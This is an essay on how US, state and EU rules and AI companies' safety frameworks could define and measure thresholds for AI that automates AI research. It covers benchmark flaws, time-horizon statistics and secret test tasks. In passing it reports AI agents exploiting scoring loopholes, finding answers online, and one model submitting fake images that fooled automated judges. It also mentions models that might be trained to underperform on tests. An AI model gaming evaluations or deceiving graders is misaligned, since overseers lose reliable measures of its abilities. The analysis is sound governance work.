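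*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company released an advanced model, so a company could use a superhuman coder internally for months before the rule applied.

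The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well. It would also let CAISI make companies specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, also describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

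A limit on capability growth needs a measure of capability. Suppose that Alder's old model completes 90% of a task suite and its new one completes 95%. The pass rate has grown by about 6%, but the number of failures has halved. A limit of 10% growth per release would allow the new model on the first measure and forbid it on the second. CAISI would have to choose the measure, and that choice could matter more than the percentage.

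In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This raises a similar problem, because a statute would have to define "much stronger" and specify which earlier model to compare against. Suppose it means twice as good as the previous model. If Alder releases five models in a year, each 20% better than the last on some agreed scale, none has to wait, even though the fifth is about 2.5 times as good as the model Alder had at the start. Drafters could avoid this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait, so that the fourth would trigger a new wait. They would still need an agreed scale. Compute would be easy to measure, but it would miss improvements from better training methods.

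California may face the same problem with an even stricter measure, a temporary moratorium on "self-improving" AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that legislators introduced it on 7 December 2026 as part of a package. Anyone applying the moratorium would have to decide whether a model is improving itself when it writes most of the code for its successor but people choose the experiments.

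None of the federal bills is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

| Instrument | What brings a model or company within it | Who decides | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10²⁶ training operations; over $500 million revenue for the fuller duties | Company applies the figures, state enforces | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
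| RAISE Act (New York) | Closely follows California | Company applies the figures, state enforces | Similar duties, faster incident reports | Due to take effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ training operations, or designation | Company notifies, Commission can designate | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Duties since August 2025, Commission fines possible since August 2026 |
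| AI Incident Reporting Act | Designated model that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI development | Commerce designates, company recognises the ability | Report within seven days | Bill, introduced June 2026 |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | A voluntary testing agreement; no threshold | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Testing and disclosure | Bill, introduced 2026 |
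| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ training operations (July version) | Commerce regulator | Transparency, incident reports, emergency power | Bill, introduced July 2026, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | Commerce regulator | No release without approval | Bill, announced 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, with limits that CAISI would set | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Government testing, limits on growth, halt orders | Discussion draft |

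### The thresholds that companies set themselves

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security. The comparator is an ordinary engineer, not the best one. But the threshold depends on the model's effect on researchers, not on its performance on tasks, and a good assistant might make one researcher twice as productive and another hardly faster. Because no one can now run an experiment on researchers as they worked in 2024, OpenAI would also have to reconstruct the baseline from its records.

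Under OpenAI's policy, a model can reach the "Critical" level in either of two ways. The first is to be a "superhuman research scientist agent". The second is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and to sustain that pace for several months. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

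The one-fifth figure makes this second route to "Critical" unusually precise. The route is also slow, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. If "several months" means four, a company producing a new generation every four weeks would have built about four generations before confirming that it had crossed the threshold. The alternative route could give an earlier warning, but "superhuman research scientist" raises all the difficulties of "superhuman coder" as well as the difficulty of assessing research judgement.

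Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has one threshold based on a model's effects and another based on its abilities. The acceleration threshold applies when a company's use of a model has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The automation threshold applies when a model can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities", at roughly comparable cost. For both, the framework calls for tighter security and, before large-scale use, a review of the safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough).

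The automation threshold sensibly uses the team as its unit, since a team's work includes planning, reviewing and repairs that a list of separate tasks can miss. But "any team", like "any coding task", could mean at least one or every one. If Alder adopted this wording and its system could replace a five-person team that tunes training software but not the cluster specialists, the system would pass under the first reading and fail under the second. The cost condition is also much weaker than the forecasters' requirement, since an AI that cost as much as the people it replaced could qualify.

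Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research, expressed as an acceleration of progress. The outside review *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores reflect matters such as governance and safeguards as well as how precisely the thresholds are worded. Almost none of the companies had specified the capability at which they would pause development, though they have been readier to define when they will add security.

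A company can tolerate some vagueness in its own policy because the people who wrote the threshold also decide whether a model has reached it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. Once California or the EU holds a company to such a policy, an outsider has to apply the same wording, and the company has a reason to keep it vague, because a precise threshold makes a violation easier to prove.

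### Two wordings against the checklist

The table applies the checklist for an administrable test to one example from a legislator, the AI Incident Reporting Act, and one from a company, OpenAI's "High" level.

| The test must state | AI Incident Reporting Act | OpenAI's "High" level |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes: national security and public safety | Yes: preventing severe harm |
| Who or what crosses the line | A designated model | A model, judged by its effect on OpenAI's researchers |
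| Task suite and reference codebases | Missing | Missing |
| Human comparator | Missing | Type given, but not how to find or test such people |
| Scaffold, attempts and human help | Only "when unprompted" | Missing from the threshold |
| Pass rate and allowance for error | Missing: "materially" | Missing: "equivalent" |
| Formulas for speed and cost | Missing | Missing |
| Testing body and its access | No tester, but Commerce can demand records | OpenAI tests its own models |
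| Consequence and start date | Yes: a report within seven days | Security controls, without a fixed deadline |
| Disputes | A hearing before any penalty; little else | Internal decision, no outside appeal |
| Revision | Commerce can change thresholds and add reportable events | OpenAI can revise the policy |

The bill is strongest on legal mechanisms, and OpenAI's policy is strongest on the human comparison. Neither contains a measurement that two people could make independently and expect to agree on. For example, if OpenAI's researchers finished projects 40% faster with a new model, an official would still not know whether a mid-career human assistant would have made them 30% or 60% faster in 2024.

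Congress could combine the two by keeping the bill's reporting duty and having the Commerce Department define "materially accelerate" by comparison with an experienced engineer on named tasks. The department could fill most of the gaps this way because the bill already lets it set capability thresholds and issue regulations.

The agency could not remove "when unprompted" because the phrase would be in the statute. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself what the phrase means, and a company that had failed to report a very capable agent that acts only on instructions would have a good argument that the duty never applied. Congress could avoid this by deleting the phrase or replacing it with a limit on human help, such as no more instruction than an experienced engineer would need for the same task.

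## Which tasks and codebases could stand for "any coding task"?

A test of "any coding task" has to use a sample, because nobody can list every task an engineer might face. Pollsters define a population, such as registered voters, get a list of its members and pick names at random. A rule about coding AI would similarly need a list of tasks, or *sampling frame*, and a method for drawing from it. Otherwise, a score would apply only to the tasks somebody happened to collect.

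Such collections can be lopsided. SWE-bench, a widely used suite of bug fixes, takes its 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 850 from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and 386 from SymPy, which does algebra. These two projects supply more than half, although neither has much to do with training AI models.

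### A frame for an AI company's engineering work

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing and debugging code and collecting data. Running one can mean spreading it over many machines and watching for failures. The forecasters' definition of a superhuman coder leaves choosing ideas to people, so a frame for coding would cover the other three stages.

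The population could be every engineering task over an hour long that frontier developers finished in a given year. Testers would sort the tasks into categories and draw at random from each one, so that the sample includes enough rare but important jobs, such as repairing a training cluster, to measure performance on them. The categories and figures below are invented.

| Kind of work | Share of tasks | Share of engineers' hours | System A completes | System B completes |
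|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training infrastructure | 5% | 25% | 40% | 85% |
| Data pipelines | 25% | 15% | 95% | 80% |
| Performance tuning | 5% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Debugging | 20% | 20% | 85% | 85% |
| Code review | 25% | 10% | 95% | 80% |
| Evaluation code | 20% | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| **Overall, weighted by tasks** | | | **90%** | **84%** |
| **Overall, weighted by hours** | | | **73%** | **85%** |

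With a pass mark of 85%, only System A passes if every task counts equally, and only System B passes if tasks are weighted by the hours they take. Hours seem the better weight for a law meant to detect faster research, because they reflect how a company's engineers spend their time. But "any" suggests that excelling at one kind of work shouldn't make up for failing at another. A rule could therefore add a minimum score for each category. If the minimum were 75%, System A would fail on training infrastructure and performance tuning, whatever weights the agency used.

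A less obvious defect of weights based on hours is that automating more work can move a system further from the threshold. Suppose a company hands all its data pipelines, code review and evaluation code to System A. Its engineers now spend their time only on the other three categories, and if the agency updates the weights to match, System A's score drops from 73% to 60%. To avoid this, the agency could keep using the weights from a base year, preferably one before AI took over much of the work.

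Companies would have to supply the figures for that year. Chan and colleagues suggest using time-tracking software to record how researchers spend their days. For other sensitive measures, they suggest confidential reports, which a government could combine into industry-wide totals. If an agency combined the hours in the same way, it could apply one set of weights to every company without publishing any company's staffing.

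The frame also has to include work that a computer can't easily mark. Designers of task suites tend to leave it out, and models may be worse at it. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

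### What the existing suites measure

An agency would save time by adopting an existing test suite, but its choice of suite could determine which companies the law covers. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the announcement of a coding model, compares seven models on four suites. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first on three of them. On the fourth, Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored 89.9%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4% and Cognition's SWE-2 at 92.8%. A law with a 90% pass mark on that suite would have covered Claude Fable 5.1 and SWE-2 but not GPT-6 Astra. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3%, less than half the score of either of those rivals.

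The best-known suite of bug-fixing tasks is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 SWE-bench problems checked by software engineers. A model gets a description of a bug and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a proposed change to the code. The patch succeeds if it passes hidden tests for the bug and doesn't break anything that worked before. The marking is cheap and repeatable, which would suit a regulator, but the tests have proved unreliable.

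In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another, the description covered only one of the three bugs that the tests covered.

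That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the suite. If correct solutions could pass them only by luck, the highest honest score would be around 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A system could then have met a statutory pass mark of 95% only by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests required.

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included test problems or their answers, which is likely when the problems come from public projects. OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the test problems. All three could reproduce details of some original repairs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of a problem's description and repair when given only its identification number.

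OpenAI recommended a harder suite, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that suite too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If 30% were broken, at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that incomplete repairs passed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that models had also found answers in the projects' records of past changes, which led the testing firm Artificial Analysis to drop the suite.

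Auditors disagree on how many tasks are bad. OpenAI's engineers marked 249 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while its AI-assisted review marked 200. The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole suite, in which 15–24% of the tasks were classed as unsolvable, a narrower category than "broken". In litigation, each side could probably find an expert to support its preferred figure.

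**Research engineering.** RE-Bench is much closer to an AI company's work. Its seven problems include speeding up a kernel (a small program that runs on an AI chip) and training an old language model to answer questions. It scores agents on how much they improve the result, with 0 for the starting code and 1 for an expert's reference solution. The AI 2027 forecasters estimated that the best human would score about 1.5. That estimate is useful for a test that compares an agent with a human, but each of the seven problems determines a seventh of the average. The agent can also measure its own progress as it works. Schwarz notes that work at a company includes dividing a project among a team and combining the pieces, which RE-Bench doesn't test.

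Suites like this are also becoming too easy. Models now usually match or beat the skilled humans whom METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, according to Kinniment and colleagues. A harder alternative is FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators took 48 published computer science papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution and asked agents to write something better within five hours, without internet access. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 28. An agent that had merely memorised the published code would not pass, because it has to beat that code. The comparator is also a specialist in each problem, which is one reasonable reading of "the best engineer".

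**Changes a project would accept.** FrontierCode tests whether the people who run a project, its *maintainers*, would *merge* the AI's change, meaning add it to the official code. Cognition built the original version with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what would make them reject a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution that fails any of these "blocking" criteria gets zero. The rest get a score based on a weighted list of qualities, such as good tests and following the project's conventions.

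The instructions are deliberately short, so the agent has to work out some of what the maintainer wants. For example, if they mention a bug in one part of the code that also exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent should fix both. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a second version with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, and Anthropic has since reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

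A statute that used FrontierCode scores would have to specify the measure, the set of tasks and the version of the benchmark. The 49.1% is an average score, and since acceptable solutions can lose points for minor faults, the share of acceptable solutions may be higher. The choice of tasks matters even more. On the original version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A new version can also change the gap between models. Opus 5.5 was less than five points ahead of SWE-2 on version 1.1 and more than 21 points ahead on version 2.0.

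**Paid freelance projects.** The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 jobs from the freelance site Upwork. Professionals have already done all of them, taking a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports a best result of 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

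These projects come from a real market and weren't invented to be easy to mark. But it is the wrong market for this law, because the jobs include architecture, animation and audio production, and few resemble engineering at an AI company. A superhuman coder could score badly because it can't edit video. The method of judging the work is more useful to a drafter than the projects.

| Suite | What counts as success | Best result | Main problem as a legal test |
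|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing hidden tests | 80.9% when OpenAI dropped it | Flawed tests and memorised answers |
| RE-Bench | Improving a measured result | Models usually match or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimisation tasks | Only seven problems, with constant feedback |
| FrontierCS 2 | Beating the authors' code | 58% | Isolated pieces of published research |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Meeting maintainers' written criteria | 49.1% | Open-source projects, not AI training systems |
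| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the work | 41.3% | Mostly not coding |

None of these would be enough as the whole test. FrontierCode probably has the best method for ordinary software work, and FrontierCS 2 for research code. Neither covers the training cluster, so an agency would have to commission that part itself.

### When is a task "completed"?

A pass rate is the share of tasks that a system completes, so the definition of "completed" affects the score as much as the choice of tasks does. METR has twice compared automatic tests with human review. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half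 of the patches that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

METR made that adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches they reviewed, all of which the projects had already merged. METR therefore counted a 34% acceptance rate for a model's patches as a score of 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored an average of 24 points lower under human review than on the automatic tests.

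An earlier experiment, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers examined 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, compared with 1.3 hours for the original maintainers to do an average task from scratch.

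These models are now old, and they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The exact gap is therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the experiments are still a good reason for a drafter not to define "completed" as "passes the tests".

Defining success as "merged" would also cause trouble. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,000 changes that AI agents submitted to projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some weren't merged because reviewers abandoned them or because someone had already submitted the same change. A company could lower its AI's merge rate by leaving the AI's changes unreviewed.

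A more workable definition would be based on reviewers' decisions under fixed conditions. For example, a task might be complete if the change passes hidden tests, breaks nothing that worked before, and satisfies two of three experienced reviewers after at most one round of comments. The reviewers should judge human work at the same time, without knowing which is which. If they accept 68% of good human patches, a law that requires 95% acceptance for an AI sets a standard that the human comparator can't meet. The law could instead require the AI's acceptance rate to be at least as high as the human one.

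Replacing the reviewers with AI would be cheaper but, for now, risky. The Center for AI Safety, which co-developed the Remote Labor Index, tried automated judges on it, and the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold, 新智元 reports. In one case GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself.

How strict the definition should be depends on what the trigger does. A patch that takes 26 minutes to repair but would have taken 78 minutes to write saves the engineer about two-thirds of the work, even though METR would count the task as a failure. A law that only requires notice could reasonably count such patches, because they may already be speeding up research. A law that restricts a company should probably require work that people would accept, because that makes it much easier to defend the claim that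 AI can do the engineers' job.

### Whose code should the test use?

A *reference codebase* is the existing software in which testers set the tasks. Public code is the easiest to defend in court, because a company, a rival or a professor can rerun the test and look for mistakes. This is why outsiders could audit SWE-Bench Pro. But public code is likely to be in the training data, and an agent with internet access can look up the answer. METR excluded several runs of the 2025 experiment because the agent had found the human's patch on GitHub.

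Testers can make it harder for a model to copy an existing solution by cutting off the internet, deleting the project's history and changing the tasks. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project actually adopted, so a model that recites the adopted version may fail. The law would still need a rule for cases where a company claims that its model passed from memory. The company should have to prove that claim, because it knows what it trained the model on and the government mostly doesn't.

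A company's own code is the most realistic choice. Epoch AI built a test from its employees' regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a later round, in which none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capability, so an official could not have learned this from the index alone.

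But private code differs from company to company. If Alder's software is well documented and Birch's is a mess, the same model could pass at Alder and fail at Birch. Alder could also give the official mostly tasks that its AI does badly. To prevent this, the official would need to draw tasks directly from the company's records, which would require access to some of its most valuable secrets.

The human engineers' speed would also depend on how well they know the code. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of METR's time-horizon suite, points out that METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster on tasks from METR's codebase than the outsiders it had hired. A system that works 60 times as fast as the outsiders would be only about 3 to 12 times as fast as the insiders. It would meet a thirtyfold speed requirement only if it were compared with the outsiders, so a test on private code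 should specify how long the human engineers must have worked with that code.

Results from private code are also hard to publish. Anthropic removed a lot of evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, it said, it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but a court reviewing an order to stop work would need to see the evidence withheld from the public.

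The government could instead commission a codebase that no model has seen and test every company on it. Writing the tasks would be affordable. At FrontierCode's minimum of 40 hours each, 150 tasks would take 6,000 hours, or $1.2 million at an assumed $200 an hour. The codebase itself would cost much more, especially if it had to run on enough chips to produce realistic cluster faults. It would also lack the forgotten shortcuts and half-finished repairs that real software accumulates. The private code of an AI company that has closed might be cheaper and more realistic, but it would be suitable only if no other developer had already acquired it for training.

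It seems best to mix tasks from different sources. Most could use commissioned or purchased code, so that every company faces the same test, and a smaller group could use public code that anyone can inspect. If a system scores 95% on the public tasks and 60% on private tasks that human engineers find equally hard, the testers have good reason to suspect contamination. Tasks from the company's own code could be a further check when the legal consequence would be as severe as a pause.

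### Secret tasks and the right to object

Keeping the private tasks secret prevents a company from training a model on the answers, or training it to fail if failing would keep it below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents the company from showing that the tasks are flawed. The SWE-bench audits suggest that the government shouldn't expect a court to take the quality of a hidden test on trust, because both suites had looked sound enough to recommend until someone examined individual tasks.

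A company trying to stay below the threshold would also complain about tests that let incomplete work pass, since those raise its score, but it would have no reason to mention tests that reject correct solutions. Those were the most common fault in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. The agency would have to look for them itself, ideally before the evaluation begins, by having several engineers solve each task independently and checking that their correct solutions pass.

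Publishing everything except the live tasks would resolve some of the conflict. The agency could release the sampling frame, the weights, the marking rules and perhaps 20 sample tasks with full solutions and human results. Companies could then challenge the method before anyone takes the test, while mistakes are still easy to fix.

For the live tasks, an independent expert could examine the company's objections under a duty of secrecy. *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), a US labour case, is a partial precedent. A union wanted to see an aptitude test that its members had failed. The Supreme Court held that the labour board could not order the employer to give the questions directly to the union, partly because a leak could have made the test useless. The employer had been willing to let a psychologist see them instead. An AI company has more at stake in a pause than in a report, so a court might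 insist that the company's lawyers and at least one expert of its own see the disputed tasks, with penalties for leaks.

Without revealing the tasks, the reviewer could report how many of them the company had challenged, how many challenges succeeded and whether they changed the result. METR was similarly free to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

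The law must also specify how a successful challenge changes the score. Suppose Alder's system completes 192 of 200 tasks, or 96%, and the pass mark is 95%. Alder then shows that six of the tasks it passed had lax tests. If the agency deletes those tasks, the score is 186 out of 194, which is still 95.9%. If it counts them as failures, the score is 186 out of 200, or 93%, which is below the pass mark. Deletion is fairer if nobody knows whether the system did the work, but reviewers should examine the six solutions and mark them properly where they can.

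When the agency retires a task, it can publish it with the answers, the marks and any objections. Companies and researchers could then check past decisions, and if they found that a task was defective, that might justify reopening a decision. Future models will probably train on published tasks, so those tasks can't return to the secret pool. The agency therefore needs a replacement ready before it publishes a task.

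## What score would count as passing, and how certain must it be?

Once an agency has chosen the tasks, it could write a rule that a system passes if it completes at least 90% of them on its first attempt, in a thirtieth of the time and at a thirtieth of the cost of an engineer with five years' experience at a frontier developer. The test would have to establish this with 95% confidence. The confidence level matters most when a result is close to the threshold.

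### Which engineer?

The forecasters' "best engineer" is hard to measure. To find the best of 1,000 engineers, an agency would have to test all 1,000, and the top score might be partly luck. It would also need to find the best engineer in each speciality. These engineers' time is the most expensive for a company, and one long task could occupy them for a week.

Typical professionals are easier to recruit than top ones, and testers can average over many of them. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled people with about five years' experience who generally haven't seen the code before. A rule could instead set the bar at a top percentile of such a group, but that needs more people. Among 50 engineers, the 90th percentile depends on the fastest five or so, and the 99th depends on one at most.

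What "30 times faster" means depends on which engineer is the baseline. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), implies that people's times on the same task typically differ by a factor of about 2.3. If speeds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that factor is one standard deviation, an engineer at the 90th percentile is 2.9 times as fast as the median engineer, and one at the 99th is about seven times as fast. A system 30 times as fast as the median engineer would then be only about four times as fast as the engineer at the 99th percentile. To be 30 times as fast as that engineer, it would have to be about 200 times as fast as the median. The true gap between engineers is probably smaller, because some of the variation in times comes from luck on a particular attempt.

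Human results should also inform the pass rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's method, reports 558 human attempts at tasks lasting from a minute to many hours, of which 286 (51%) succeeded. Some people presumably gave up on unfamiliar work that they could have finished with more time or a colleague's help. Still, a 90% pass mark on those tasks would require an AI to be far more reliable than skilled professionals were under the same conditions.

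### Attempts, time and money

An agency has to fix the number of attempts allowed per task before testing, because it can't work out the effect of retries from a formula. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Counting any success among six attempts would have raised its score from roughly 50% to no more than about 67%. If a system had an even chance of success on every attempt, the same rule would raise its score to 98%. It seems fair to allow several attempts if the system itself chooses which one to submit, and if the time and cost of all of them count.

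Speed depends on the equipment as well as the AI. METR doesn't publish how long agents take, because the time varies too much depending on which company runs the model and how testers set up the agent. It says only that agents are typically "several times faster" than people on the tasks they complete. A legal speed test would have to specify the chips, how many each agent may use, and whether other users are sharing them.

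A model that a company uses only internally has no price, so the rule needs another measure of cost, such as the market rent of the chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that some AI researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of compute a day. At $200 an hour, that would buy 115 hours of a human engineer's time. To be 30 times cheaper than the engineer, the agents would have to do 3,450 hours' worth of engineering that day, as much as about 430 people would do. Agents can therefore be well worth their cost to a company and still fail a test that requires them to be 30 times cheaper than humans.

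### How testers calculate a time horizon

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are. METR's *time horizon* partly avoids this problem by measuring ability by task length. It is the working time a skilled person needs for tasks the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A rule could set the passing score at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week.

To measure it, METR first pays people to do each task and times them, typically collecting about four attempts per task. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of four, six and nine hours give ∛(4 × 6 × 9) = 6 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical review of the method.

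METR then runs the AI on the same tasks, usually six times each, and records each success or failure. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent exploited a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If p is the probability of success and t is the human time, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the system's ability and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

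Suppose that α is 2.4 and β is 0.6, with t in hours. This slope makes the 80% time horizon about a fifth of the 50% one, which is roughly the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found. The same system then has all of these time horizons:

| Required probability of success | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.3 hours |
| 95% | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

A statute that gave a number of hours without a probability would therefore mean almost nothing. The lower rows are also much less reliable. METR declines to publish a 99% time horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no system could succeed 99% of the time at any length.

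A 40-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, since agents usually finish faster. It doesn't cover everything an employee does in a week. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who set the times were new to them. A company and a regulator could easily interpret "can do a week of an engineer's work" differently, so the statute should refer to the calculation itself.

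The curve can give odd results where there are few tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon was 59 minutes, even though it completed about 60% of the tasks that take people between one and two hours. *How to game the METR plot* explains that the model failed every two-to-four-hour task, which pulled the whole curve down. A handful of tasks could therefore determine whether a model meets a legal threshold, and a company would have good reason to train its model on that type of task, or to avoid doing so.

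Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks don't get steadily harder for AI as they take humans longer. Difficulty barely increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their more flexible curve predicts AI successes better than the standard one and gives different time horizons for some models. In a dispute, a company could hire a respectable statistician to defend whichever curve favored it. The regulation should therefore specify one curve and include the code used to fit it.

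### METR's update of 20 November 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to distinguish the best models. In January it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A statutory threshold of 40 hours would have been well beyond what the leading test could reliably measure.

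The November update by Kinniment and colleagues introduced tasks that take people much longer. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours. Time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the original study of 2019 to early 2025. At the faster pace, time horizons would rise from 27 to 40 hours in about two months.

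*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same result as tasks of about a working week. That is reasonable for a news report, but 27 hours is only about three and a half working days, and an official applying a 40-hour threshold could not round it up.

Results were weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR had models score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. Yet METR's staff found none of those evaluations useful, and Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Journalists disagree on whether a model passed, and lawyers will too, at least until the bar has a published definition.

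The update's title describes relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Matt Putz, one of its contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A legislature could use only checkable tasks, which would produce a clearer score but measure a narrower range of capabilities.

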